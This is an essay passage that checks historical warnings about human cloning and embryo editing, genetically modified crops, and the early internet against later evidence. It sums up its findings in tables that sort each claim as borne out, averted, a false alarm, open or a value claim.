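The main difficulty is telling wise repugnance from prejudice. In 1958 only 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between black and white people, and by 2021 the figure was 94%. The older revulsion was nearly universal, and it was wrong. Kass's defenders can reply that opposition to cloning has lasted. In Gallup's polls since 2001, fewer than a fifth of Americans have ever called human cloning morally acceptable. But people have never had to judge cloning with a healthy cloned child in front of them, as they judged IVF after Louise Brown was born. Whether repugnance reveals a wrong is a question of values, but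 it has a poor record of predicting harm because people feel it toward both harmful and harmless things.

### Why there are no cloned children

Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned child. In December 2002 a company linked to the Raelians, a sect that believes aliens created humanity, announced one but never produced evidence.

Much of this is because cloning is difficult. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 eggs that received a transferred nucleus. Other mammals proved easier, and companies now clone dogs, cats and horses for paying customers. Monkeys are the closest animals to humans that scientists have cloned this way, and that took until 2018, although no law prevented it. A team in Shanghai produced two healthy macaques from fetal cells. When it used cells from adult monkeys, which is closer to copying a living person, it transferred 181 embryos to 42 surrogates. Two babies were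 born, and both soon died.

These results also show that Ramsey was right about the medical risk. Dozens of countries ban human cloning, and the scientists best able to try it have refused. In the United States, the House of Representatives passed a ban twice but the Senate never did, and the Food and Drug Administration claims authority over any attempt. The harm to children therefore counts as averted, though partly because cloning is technically difficult. That difficulty now offers less protection, since by 2013 a team in Oregon could make cloned human embryos for stem cells.

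### Edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. A third edited child was born in 2019. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The children's fathers had HIV, but fertility clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm. At least one twin kept a working copy of the gene, and neither received the natural variant known to protect people from HIV. The Chinese government charged him with "illegal medical practices", and he served three years in prison, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*.

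This case fits Rifkin's argument better than anything in ordinary gene therapy, because the first person to alter human heredity tried to give healthy embryos a protective trait rather than cure a disease.

The births of three gene-edited children do not bear out the fear for the species. They are a tiny part of the 130 million or so births each year, and even widespread medical use would change the gene pool slowly. Suppose 1% of the copies of a gene are faulty, and the one baby in 10,000 who inherits two faulty copies has a disease. If doctors corrected both copies in every affected embryo, the faulty share would fall from 1% to 0.99% in a generation. Halving it would take about 100 generations, or more than 2,500 years, because nearly all the faulty copies are in healthy carriers. Only editing healthy people on a huge scale could alter the species quickly.

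Companies are now trying to make embryo editing respectable. In June 2025 Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) described Bootstrap Bio, a Californian company that hoped to prevent inherited diseases or enhance desirable traits. In August the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) about a New York venture she had named Manhattan Project, after the programme that built the atomic bomb. It became Manhattan Genomics, then closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, Undark (2026) reports. Tie then started Origin Genomics, which says it will correct only genes that cause severe disease and will have an independent ethics board oversee its work. Another company, Preventive, is also researching embryo editing (Genetic Literacy Project's *A third start-up joins the race to create ethically-acceptable CRISPR babies* (2025)).

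Ordinary gene therapy may strengthen these companies' case. As it helps more people with sickle cell disease live to have children, there will be more couples in which both partners have the disease, and embryo selection can't help them.

Since 2015 Congress has barred the US drug regulator from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, which still blocks any such birth under US law. Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give seriously ill patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way round this, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026). In May 2025 three international and American cell and gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium. Research has continued, and in June 2026 scientists reported editing one-cell human embryos.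 Others feared the work would "open the floodgates" (Tangermann (2026), *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). In September Origin was still testing its method on cells in the laboratory, according to Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026).

### Too hard, forbidden or only late

Forecasts of enhanced people have failed so far mainly because the science is harder than people imagined. The traits that companies now score in embryos, such as intelligence, depend on too many genes for a few edits to matter much. Most of the variants that affect height, for example, change it by about a millimetre. The 1982 commission wrote that predictable changes to such traits were highly unlikely in the foreseeable future.

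Rules have done more to hold back edited babies. He Jiankui's small team showed that an edited embryo can become a living child, and many laboratories have the same tools. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but the health ministry called it premature and he did not go ahead. China made implanting edited or cloned embryos a crime in 2021. No further births have come to light. Safety is also a reason for restraint, because in 2020 researchers found that CRISPR can make embryos lose large pieces of a chromosome, or a whole one. If a company solves that problem, restraint will depend more on the rules.

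The cures arrived, but later than expected. The predicted commercial market in altered children may also arrive late, since the companies that would create one appeared 45 years after the religious leaders wrote to Carter.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| **Ramsey, 1970, and Kass, 1997** | |
| Cloning will endanger the children | Averted, with help from technical difficulty |
| Cloned children will have a confused sense of identity | Open: there are none |
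| Repugnance can show that cloning is wrong | Value claim |
| **Religious leaders' letter, 1980** | |
| No agency oversees genetic engineering adequately | Borne out |
| People will use genetics to "correct" minds and societies | Open: some companies hope to enhance traits, but none has done so |
| **President's Commission, 1982** | |
| Gene therapy may harm patients through a misplaced gene | Borne out by the leukaemias; Gelsinger died of a reaction to the virus |
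| Altering embryos will not soon be useful to doctors | Held |
| Human cloning may never be possible | Open, but much weaker since Dolly |
| **Religious leaders' resolution, 1983** | |
| Once human genetic engineering begins, there is no logical place to stop | False alarm so far for treating patients; open for embryos |
| Germline engineering threatens the human species | Open: only three known children |
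| Nobody has the right to decide for the whole species | Value claim |
| **Baltimore, 1983** | |
| Altering human heredity is many years away | Held: it took 35 years |

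## Genetically modified crops

Farmers have planted genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale since 1996, so forecasts about them are easier to check than forecasts about edited embryos, from which only three children are known to have been born. Plant scientists make GM crops by inserting a gene, often from a bacterium, into a plant's DNA. Nearly all the GM crops on sale are herbicide-tolerant, insect-resistant or both. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, that kills the weeds around them. Insect-resistant crops, known as Bt crops, make an insecticide using genes from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. In 2024 farmers harvested 205 million hectares of GM crops, including 48% of the world's soybeans, maize, cotton and canola, according to *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024* (Brookes, 2026).

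The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American campaign group, gave the most detailed warnings of the 1990s, but the most famous came from the Prince of Wales, now King Charles III. In *The Seeds of Disaster*, published in the Daily Telegraph in June 1998, he wrote that GM took mankind into "realms that belong to God, and to God alone". In 2008 he said the technology was "guaranteed to cause the biggest disaster environmentally of all time", according to the environmental news site edie. Asilomar's containment rules did not help with GM crops, which have to grow outdoors.

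### Danger to people who eat the crops

In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Institute in Aberdeen, said on television that rats fed GM potatoes had stunted growth and weakened immune systems. The institute suspended him. Farmers Weekly's *Review of work of GM scientist* (1999) quotes him as calling people who eat GM food "unwitting guinea pigs in a mass experiment".

The potatoes carried a snowdrop gene for a lectin, a protein that deters insects. Six independent reviewers examined the data for the Royal Society's *Review of data on possible toxicity of GM potatoes* (1999) and found serious flaws. The GM potatoes had almost 20% less protein than the ordinary ones, so rats in the 110-day trial received extra protein, which could have caused the differences. The people measuring the organs apparently knew what each rat had eaten. The researchers also made many comparisons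 between small groups of rats. Twenty independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level would give a 64% chance of at least one false positive.

Ewen and Pusztai (1999) published a narrower result in *The Lancet*, in *Effect of diets containing genetically modified potatoes expressing Galanthus nivalis lectin*. For ten days they fed one group of six rats GM potatoes, a second group ordinary potatoes and a third ordinary potatoes with added lectin, according to a press report reposted by the farm-policy group IATP. They attributed growth of the stomach lining to the lectin but thought the genetic modification might have caused other changes in the gut. Including the added-lectin group was a sensible way to separate the effects of the lectin from those of the modification. But with six rats a group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of nearly two standard deviations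 or more, and there was still no group on a low-protein diet of ordinary food. The journal's editor, Richard Horton, said publication was "not a vindication" of the earlier claims.

The Royal Society added that even a perfect study of one potato could not show whether GM foods in general were harmful. Likewise, the safety of one crop is little evidence that the next is safe. A UCS fact sheet, reprinted in part in Hagedorn's *Scientific Basis of Risks Associated with Transgenic Crops* (2000), warned that engineers might move an allergen into a food that allergic people would not know to avoid. University of Nebraska researchers had found such a transfer in a soybean with a Brazil-nut protein. The developer, Pioneer Hi-Bred, averted the harm by abandoning the soybean before sale.

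The broadest check, the US National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), reviewed more than 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that the GM foods on sale were less safe than their conventional counterparts. It also found that cancer, obesity, kidney disease, coeliac disease and food allergies had not risen faster in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, than in Britain and western Europe, where they ate very little. A comparison of whole countries would miss a small or rare effect, but it is good evidence against the mass harm that Pusztai's phrase suggested.

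Fear of GM foods persisted despite the evidence against it. In a 2018 Pew survey, 49% of Americans said GM foods were worse for health than other foods. In 2002 Zambia's president, Levy Mwanawasa, rejected American GM maize as "poison" when nearly three million Zambians were short of food. Nobody has established how many people, if any, died because of his decision.

### Genes in wild plants

In 1993 Margaret Mellon and Jane Rissler of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that crop genes might turn wild plants into aggressive weeds, and that crops carrying virus genes might produce a "supervirus". They accused the US Department of Agriculture of "armchair analysis", according to the trade newsletter BioWorld. An official answered that there had been "hundreds and hundreds" of field tests, but admitted they were not long-term.

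Genes from GM crops did escape. *The evolutionary origins of pesticide resistance* describes how herbicide tolerance passed from GM canola to a weedy relative and persisted for six years without spraying. GM bentgrass, bred for golf courses, spread from trial plots and became established in the wild. In eastern Oregon it became a nuisance in irrigation ditches because glyphosate could not kill it.

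Michael Crawley and colleagues tested whether GM crops would become invasive by planting GM and ordinary versions of four crops in twelve British habitats and following them for ten years. In 2001 they reported that the GM plants were no more invasive or persistent than the ordinary ones. A gene for surviving glyphosate does not help a plant that nobody sprays. The result does not cover genes for tolerating salt or drought, which could help wild plants more. Farmers have grown papaya with a virus gene since the late 1990s, and nobody has traced a new virus to it.

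The Prince of Wales also warned that GM crops would contaminate other farmers' harvests. He was right, though the damage was mostly commercial. In 2006 traces of an unapproved GM rice turned up in American supplies and closed export markets, and in 2011 Bayer, which owned the rice, agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million.

### Resistant weeds

In 1990 a coalition of environmental and farm groups published *Biotechnology's Bitter Harvest*, which forecast that herbicide-tolerant crops would lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying. Mellon (2012) argues in *The Trojan Horse of Biotechnology* that the report "nailed the resistance issue from the get go". The passage she quotes predicts that weeds would become resistant by exchanging genes with related crops. The Prince of Wales gave the same cause in 1998.

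Some scientists, including Monsanto's, thought weeds were very unlikely to become resistant to glyphosate, partly because of an estimate that resistance genes occurred at a frequency of about one in 20 million. Even at that frequency, there would be many resistant weeds across a large area. A field with 100 weed seedlings per square metre has a million per hectare, so if one plant in 20 million were resistant, there would be one for every 20 hectares. The 1.7 million hectares of GM crops planted in 1996 would have held about 85,000 resistant seedlings.

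Alcántara‐de la Cruz, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Thirty years of glyphosate‐resistant crops and weeds*, count 62 glyphosate-resistant weed species in 31 countries, with almost half of the reported cases in the United States. ATTRA's *Study Documents Substantial Decline in Glyphosate Weed-Control Efficacy as Weeds Develop Resistance* describes North American field trials in which glyphosate became less effective against all seven major weeds studied, with control falling by up to 31.6% within a decade.

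Weeds that survive weedkiller did spread, but rarely through crossing. Soybeans and maize have no wild relatives in the American Midwest to cross with. Farmers sprayed the same chemical year after year, and the few weeds that could survive it multiplied. Keeping crops away from their wild relatives would prevent crossing, but slowing this kind of evolution requires varying the weedkillers and using other methods, such as crop rotation. The UCS fact sheet that Hagedorn used in 2000 named both routes, so it deserves more credit than the 1990 report.

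Defenders of GM crops point out that herbicide resistance is older than the crops. The *International Herbicide-Resistant Weed Database* (Heap, 2026) lists 274 weed species that resist some herbicide, and the first glyphosate-resistant weed appeared in Australia in 1996, before GM crops could have caused it there. But GM crops let farmers spray glyphosate on growing soybeans and maize across whole regions, and the rate of new resistant species rose from about one every two years before 2004 to three a year from 2004 to 2019.

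Whether farmers also sprayed more in total depends on the comparison. Brookes, a consultant whose earlier studies had industry funding, estimates that GM crops cut pesticide use by 6.5% by weight from 1996 to 2024, compared with growing the same crops conventionally. The economist Charles Benbrook estimated in 2012 that they had added 183 million kilograms of pesticide use in the United States by 2011. Both found that Bt crops reduced insecticide use, so they disagree about herbicides.

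### Resistant insects

In 1998, six entomologists writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that insects would evolve resistance to Bt crops. One of them, Fred Gould, thought resistance could take as little as four years to evolve without refuges (plots of ordinary plants near the Bt crop), according to American Scientist's *Wrangling Over Refuge* (1999). More than 40 industry and farm groups objected to stricter rules because nobody had found resistance to Bt crops in the field.

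Refuges of non-Bt plants work by supplying many ordinary insects for the few resistant ones to mate with. If one bollworm in a million can survive Bt and a district has 100 million bollworms, about 100 resistant insects survive in the Bt cotton. A refuge on 4% of the land produces four million ordinary ones, so nearly every resistant insect mates with an ordinary one. If resistance requires two copies of the gene, their offspring die on Bt plants.

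Pests still developed resistance, but unevenly. *Benefits, concerns, and sustainable alternatives to genetically modified crops* reports three cases in 2005 and 26 by 2020, in 11 species. In Arizona, where farmers planted refuges, the pink bollworm stayed vulnerable to Bt cotton for more than a decade. In India, where few farmers planted them, resistant pink bollworms appeared within about seven years. The resistance that entomologists had warned about therefore developed where people ignored the warning, and acting on it partly prevented the problem.

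Pusztai's rat study got far more publicity than either resistance warning, but the resistance warnings were the accurate ones. People can easily imagine being poisoned by their food, whereas resistance costs farmers money years later. The American government required refuges for Bt crops on the entomologists' advice but made no comparable rule for glyphosate, and resistant weeds became a bigger problem than resistant insects.

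### Butterflies and farmland wildlife

In May 1999 John Losey and colleagues at Cornell University reported feeding monarch caterpillars milkweed leaves dusted with Bt maize pollen. Within four days 44% had died, while no caterpillars died on leaves with ordinary pollen or no pollen. The researchers had judged the amount of pollen by eye, and the caterpillars had nothing else to eat. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *FOODWEB* (2000) presented an Iowa study, which used pollen from field plots, as confirmation.

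In 2001 American and Canadian scientists published measurements from maize fields in several regions. There was usually too little pollen on milkweed to harm caterpillars, except from one variety that was grown on under 2% of the maize area and soon left the market. In 2004 Galen Dively and colleagues found that long exposure reduced survival to adulthood by about 24%. Only about 2.4% of the breeding population was exposed in this way, so the extra deaths came to about 0.6% (0.024 × 0.24).

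The weedkiller may have done much more damage. Monarch caterpillars eat only milkweed, and John Pleasants and Karen Oberhauser estimated in 2013 that the Midwest lost 58% of its milkweed between 1999 and 2010, mostly from fields of glyphosate-tolerant crops. Other researchers attribute more of the monarch's decline to deaths during the autumn migration to Mexico. If Pleasants and Oberhauser are right, the warning that these crops would harm monarchs was correct but misidentified the cause.

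The Prince of Wales wrote that spraying GM crops with weedkiller would leave "an essentially sterile field, providing neither food nor habitat for wildlife". Britain tested this in farm-scale trials, whose main results appeared in 2003. Farmers sowed half of each field with a GM herbicide-tolerant crop and half with an ordinary one, in roughly 60 to 70 fields per crop. The GM halves of beet and spring oilseed rape fields had fewer weeds, weed seeds and butterflies. The GM maize had more weeds, partly because many farmers sprayed the ordinary maize with atrazine, a harsher chemical that the European Union was about to ban. The Prince was right about beet and rape, though "sterile" was an exaggeration. Britain has never grown GM crops commercially.

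He was less accurate about crops that make their own insecticide. He warned that they killed useful insects as well as pests, citing harm to ladybirds that ate greenfly from potatoes with a snowdrop gene and to lacewings that ate pests raised on GM maize. Bt crops are the main insecticide-making crops that farmers grow, and the 2016 academies' review found that Bt fields tended to have more insect diversity than conventional fields sprayed with insecticide.

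### Who controls the seed

The Prince of Wales thought it "entirely possible" that within ten years a few GM varieties would supply virtually all the world's soya, maize, wheat and rice, unless consumer pressure prevented it. By 2008 about 70% of soybeans were GM, but only a quarter of maize and virtually no wheat or rice. His exception for consumer pressure covers part of the shortfall, since Monsanto shelved GM wheat in 2004 after farmers feared losing export customers.

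Seed ownership did become concentrated. Between 2018 and 2020, Bayer and Corteva supplied the seed for about 72% of American maize land and 66% of soybean land. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that farmers may not grow new crops from the offspring of patented seed without permission. Patents and mergers would have caused some of this concentration without GM, because hybrid maize, which farmers must buy every year, had already made seed a large business.

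Christian Aid, the relief agency of British and Irish churches, warned in 1999 that patented GM seed would help create the conditions for famine. In 2008 Prince Charles forecast that "millions of small farmers" would lose their land, according to Farmers Weekly's *GM crops to cause global disaster, Prince Charles says*. The best evidence so far is from India, where Jonas Kathage and Matin Qaim followed 533 cotton-growing households between 2002 and 2008. Genetically modified Bt cotton raised yields per acre by 24% and profits by 50%. Insects have since become resistant, so those gains may not have lasted, but GM seed has not caused famine or mass eviction.

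### God's domain

The Prince exempted some medical uses from his religious objection, so it is harder to read as a rule against moving genes between species, which is how drug companies make insulin. His factual premise, that such species could never mix naturally, is also too strong. In 2015 researchers found that cultivated sweet potatoes carry DNA from *Agrobacterium*, the soil bacterium that engineers use to insert genes into plants. His objection is still a value claim, though, and a natural precedent does not show that the practice is right.

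Other religious authorities disagreed with him. In 2009 a study group convened by the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, the Vatican's scientific body, strongly supported GM crops for the poor. Pope Francis was more cautious in 2015, when he wrote that there was no conclusive proof of harm to health but worried about land passing to a few owners. In 1999 Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics had called it a "moral imperative" to make GM crops available to poor countries that wanted them.

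### Golden Rice and the cost of warning

Golden Rice is the main example for that argument. In 2000 Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and colleagues announced a rice that makes beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds an estimated 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and about half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

Greenpeace objected in 2001 that an adult would have to eat about nine kilograms of cooked Golden Rice a day to get enough vitamin A. This was a fair criticism of the first version. A 2005 version had up to 23 times as much beta-carotene, which by the same calculation reduces the amount to as little as about 400 grams.

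In 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates asked Greenpeace to drop its campaign against golden rice and suggested that the opposition might be a "crime against humanity". The Philippines approved commercial planting in 2021. Greenpeace, the farmers' network MASIPAG and others challenged the approval in court, and in April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit, citing a lack of scientific consensus on safety.

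Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay in introducing golden rice had cost India about 1.4 million years of healthy life over roughly a decade, assuming the rice could have been in use from 2002. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover objected in 2016 that it was not ready. The first version had too little beta-carotene, and a later one yielded less than local varieties in trials. Potrykus replied that regulation, shaped by the critics, had slowed development. Vandals destroyed a Philippine trial of the rice in 2013. Others had destroyed 400 GM potato plants at Leeds in 2008, according to Times Higher Education's *Vandalism of GM crop puts British academic freedom under threat* (2008).

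The estimate shrinks further when other remedies are counted. Vitamin A deficiency among young Filipino children fell from 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008 without Golden Rice, while the government was handing out vitamin capsules and fortifying food. The opposition probably still led to deaths, because a cheap source of the vitamin would have reached some children whom capsules missed. But 1.4 million life-years is better read as the loss from the whole delay than as the part the critics caused. The delay since the 2024 ruling is easier to attribute to them.

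| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| **Biotechnology Working Group, 1990** | |
| Crops will pass herbicide tolerance to weeds, and farmers will spray more | Right for the wrong reasons on resistant weeds; open on total spraying |
| **Union of Concerned Scientists, 1993–2000** | |
| Crop genes will turn wild plants into aggressive weeds | False alarm for the traits grown so far, apart from bentgrass in Oregon |
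| Crops with virus genes may create a supervirus | False alarm so far, on a small area |
| GM foods may carry hidden allergens | Averted in the Brazil-nut soybean |
| Insects will become resistant to Bt crops | Borne out; refuges delayed it |
| **Pusztai, 1998** | |
| People who eat GM food are at risk of harm | False alarm for the foods on sale |
| **Prince of Wales, 1998 and 2008** | |
| Spraying will strip fields of wildlife | Borne out for beet and rape, but not for maize |
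| A few GM varieties may supply nearly all staples by 2008 | False alarm for maize; open for wheat, where buyers' resistance kept GM out |
| GM crops will cause the worst environmental disaster ever | Open: no deadline, and nothing close to it so far |
| Millions of small farmers will lose their land | Open, leaning toward false alarm |
| Moving genes between species trespasses on God's domain | Value claim |
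| **Losey and colleagues, 1999** | |
| Bt pollen may threaten monarch butterflies | False alarm for pollen; right for the wrong reasons if weedkiller caused the decline |
| **Greenpeace, 2001** | |
| Golden Rice has too little beta-carotene to help | Held for the first version; failed for the 2005 version |
| **Monsanto scientists, 1990s** | |
| Weeds are very unlikely to become resistant to glyphosate | Failed |

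## The internet: warnings of the 1990s and early 2000s

By 2025, about three-quarters of the world's people used the internet, according to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Researchers therefore have billions of users to study, but few similar people who stayed offline to compare them with.

In the early 1990s the internet mainly linked universities, government offices and enthusiasts. Businesses and households began to join in large numbers around 1995. Some critics then warned that the internet would make people lonely, expose children to pornography or divide citizens. Others doubted it would be much use.

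### Loneliness

In 1995 and 1996, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave Pittsburgh families a computer and an internet connection, then recorded how much each person used them. *Internet Paradox* (Kraut, Patterson and colleagues, 1998) reported on 169 people in 73 households during their first one to two years online. The more people used the internet, the less they talked with their families, the fewer people they kept in touch with, and the lonelier and more depressed they became. The researchers called this a paradox because the participants used the internet mainly to communicate, which usually does people good.

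The effects were small. An hour a week online was associated with a rise of 1% on the depression scale and 0.4% on the loneliness scale, and with the loss of 2.7 people from a social circle that averaged 66. Newmedia (1998), a contributor to the mailing list nettime, quoted these figures from a New York Times report and asked whether ten hours a week meant 10% more depression. By the same arithmetic, someone who spent 25 hours a week online would have no social circle, so the effect can't have increased in proportion to time online.

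Newspapers were less cautious than the researchers. The New York Times ran the headline "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace". Columbia University's *Online blues?* collects this and other headlines, and reports the objection that the sample was not random. The researchers had recruited families through school journalism programmes and community groups. These families already had unusually strong social ties, so they had more social contact to lose.

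The best evidence against the warning came from the same team, which surveyed the families again in February 1998. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) compared the results for 208 people with the earlier ones.

| Measure | Effect of more internet use in the first 12–18 months | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Social circle | Smaller | None over the whole period |
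| Talk with family | Less | None over the whole period |
| Loneliness | Higher | None after the first period |
| Depressive symptoms | Higher | Lower after the first period |
| Stress | Higher | Still higher |

They also tried to run an experiment with 446 people from households that had just bought a computer or a television. They offered free internet service to a random half of the computer buyers and gave the other half $225. Within six months, 84% of those given money had gone online anyway, compared with 94% of those offered free service, so the researchers could only compare heavier users with lighter ones. Over the year, heavier users gained larger social circles, saw more of their friends and family in person and became more trusting. They also reported slightly more stress and knew less about Pittsburgh. Extraverts who used the internet more became less lonely, but introverts who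 did so became lonelier.

In Carnegie Mellon News' *New Study Finds Internet Use To Be Less Depressing, But Stressful* (2001), Robert Kraut explained the different results by saying that the internet had become "a better place to be" since 1995. The number of Americans with home access more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998, so the participants' friends and relatives had probably joined them online. If that was the reason, the harm in the first result was real but temporary, and came from joining a network where people knew hardly anybody. But the families had also had time to get used to the internet, and the follow-up could not separate the two explanations. Either way, the warning of general loneliness was wrong about the internet of the 1990s.

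### Pornography

Time's cover story of 3 July 1995, about "cyberporn", relied on a study by Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon. The Georgetown Law Journal published the study without peer review. Time reported the study first, and on 26 June Senator Charles Grassley told the Senate that researchers had surveyed 900,000 images and that 83.5% of all computerised photographs on the internet were pornographic (*Cyberporn*, Congressional Record, 1995).

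Grassley had combined two separate figures. The 83.5% referred to pictures posted in certain newsgroups, which were public discussion boards on a system called Usenet. The 900,000 came from Rimm's 917,410 listings of files on "adult" bulletin boards, private services that customers dialled directly by modem. The bulletin boards were not part of the internet, and the listings were mostly descriptions, not pictures.

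Anyone could have checked the claim against Time's own figures. According to *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes*, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, Time reported that pornographic newsgroups carried 3% of Usenet messages and that Usenet made up 11.5% of internet traffic. By those figures, pornographic newsgroups made up about 0.35% of internet traffic (0.03 × 0.115). Donna Hoffman, a professor at Vanderbilt University, had criticised the study's methods to the Time reporter, Philip Elmer-DeWitt, while he was writing the story. In *Finding Marty Rimm* (2015), Elmer-DeWitt called the story "by far" the worst of his 35 years at the company.

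The Senate had already voted 84–16 for a ban on indecent material online, proposed by Senator James Exon, two weeks before Grassley spoke, so the study did not start the campaign for a law. In a poll reported in Time's *Online Erotica*, 42% of Americans wanted broadcast-style controls on sexual content and 48% did not. President Clinton signed the Communications Decency Act in February 1996, and in June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down its indecency provisions.

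Another part of the act, Section 230, survived. It grew out of an alternative to Exon's approach written by the congressmen Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, and it still protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. This protection, the most lasting legal result of the scare about online material, made such material easier to host.

The figure was wrong, but one fear behind it, that children would easily find pornography online, was justified. In 2010 the neuroscientists Ogi Ogas and Sai Gaddam found that about 4% of the million most visited websites were pornographic. In a 2022 survey by the charity Common Sense Media, 73% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had seen pornography online. How much this harms them is still disputed, partly because researchers cannot ethically assign children to watch it.

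Grassley also wanted to protect children from sexual predators, and this fear proved better founded. In 2023 the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received about 36 million reports of suspected online child sexual exploitation. Many reports concern the same images, so the number of victims is much smaller, but the trade is large. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic sites check visitors' ages, a narrower remedy than the one it rejected in 1997.

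### Sunstein and the "Daily Me"

Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, worried about what people would stop seeing. In his book *Republic.com* and in an essay of the same year, *Democracy and the Internet* (Sunstein, 2001), he granted that the internet helps people learn more, and faster. His argument has three steps:

1. When people can choose exactly what they read, many will choose only what they already agree with. Sunstein borrowed the name "Daily Me" for such a personal newspaper.
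2. People who talk only with others who share their views become more extreme.
3. A country of such groups loses the shared experience and mutual understanding that democracy needs.

Sunstein first presented this as a possibility. He later argued that it had happened and that the internet had polarised democracies, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Internet*. The sociologist Michael Schudson replied to the original argument in the Boston Review that people also have shared experiences in everyday life, so the concern was "not misplaced but it is exaggerated".

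The first step is the weakest. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used American data from the 2000s to measure how far conservatives and liberals kept to separate audiences. Their index is 0 if both groups meet the same mix of people and 100 if their audiences never overlap.

| Setting | Separation of conservatives and liberals |
|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 1.8 |
| Online news | 7.5 |
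| National newspapers | 10.4 |
| Neighbourhoods | 18.7 |
| People with whom one discusses politics | 39.4 |

Online news separated people by political views more than television did, but much less than the people they chose to spend time with. Facebook came closer to what Sunstein feared. In 2020 the median American user got about half of the posts in their feed from like-minded people and pages, and about 15% from those with opposing views.

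The second step has good experimental support. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes a British experiment by Sara Hobolt and colleagues in which people discussed immigration over Zoom, either with others who shared their politics or in mixed groups. Like-minded groups became more extreme and more hostile to the other side, while hostility fell in mixed groups.

It is harder to tell whether this has changed whole countries. For three months during the 2020 election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed 23,000 Facebook users about a third fewer posts from like-minded sources. They found no measurable change in the users' political attitudes. In a related Facebook experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts and found no effect on polarisation either.

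More recent experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned active American users in 2023 to either a chronological feed or one ordered by X's algorithm for seven weeks. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The effects on political opinions were 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, the researchers told PsyPost. A shift of 0.1 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

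Moving people off the algorithm did not reverse the shift. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards, according to the University of St.Gallen. This may explain why the Facebook experiments found no effect, because they removed features that people had used for years. The X experiment did not change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one.

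Another experiment did reduce that dislike. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts lower in people's X feeds, and within ten days users felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) cites this as evidence that feed design matters.

Sunstein warned that readers would isolate themselves by choice. These results support a different cause, because X chose posts for its users and moved some of them toward opinions they had not held.

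Long-term trends also count against the idea that the internet alone explains polarisation. The gap between Americans' feelings about their own party and the other one doubled between 1978 and 2020, from about 27 points to 56 on the same scale. But Gentzkow, Shapiro and Levi Boxell found that polarisation had grown most among the Americans least likely to use the internet, such as the oldest. They also found that hostility between parties had fallen over four decades in six of the 12 rich democracies they studied. The internet reached all 12, so it can't be enough on its own to polarise a country.

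### The Vatican's list

About a year after Sunstein's book, the Vatican's media office, the Pontifical Council for Social Communications, published a broader set of concerns in *Ethics in Internet* (2002). When the council's president, Archbishop John Foley, introduced it to the press, he called the internet an opportunity and a challenge, "not a threat" (Vatican, 2002). Several of the council's concerns are easy to compare with what happened.

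| Concern in 2002 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A "digital divide" between rich and poor | In 2025, 94% of people in high-income countries were online and 23% in low-income ones (ITU) |
| Less access for women | 77% of men and 71% of women were online in 2025 (ITU) |
| Censorship and disinformation by governments | The research group Freedom House reported a 15th straight year of falling internet freedom in 2025 |
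| Use of the network in international conflict | In December 2015 Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers |
| Viruses and theft of personal data | Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024 |

This is a good record, but most of the problems were already visible in 2002, although only about a tenth of the world was online. The ILOVEYOU virus, for example, had infected millions of computers in 2000. The council did foresee that these problems would last. But it didn't predict how large they would become or when, and it mostly wrote that things "can" or "may" happen, so its warnings would have been hard to prove wrong.

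The council was less accurate about causes. It wrote that deregulation had moved power from governments to transnational corporations, but it worried that the internet, as a network with no centre, encouraged "exaggerated individualism" and resistance to regulation. It did not foresee that a few companies would dominate such a network. Google now handles about nine in ten web searches, and in August 2024 a US federal judge ruled that it had illegally maintained a monopoly. Deregulation explains only a small part of this dominance. Large services also attract users because other people already use them, and they collect more data with which to improve.

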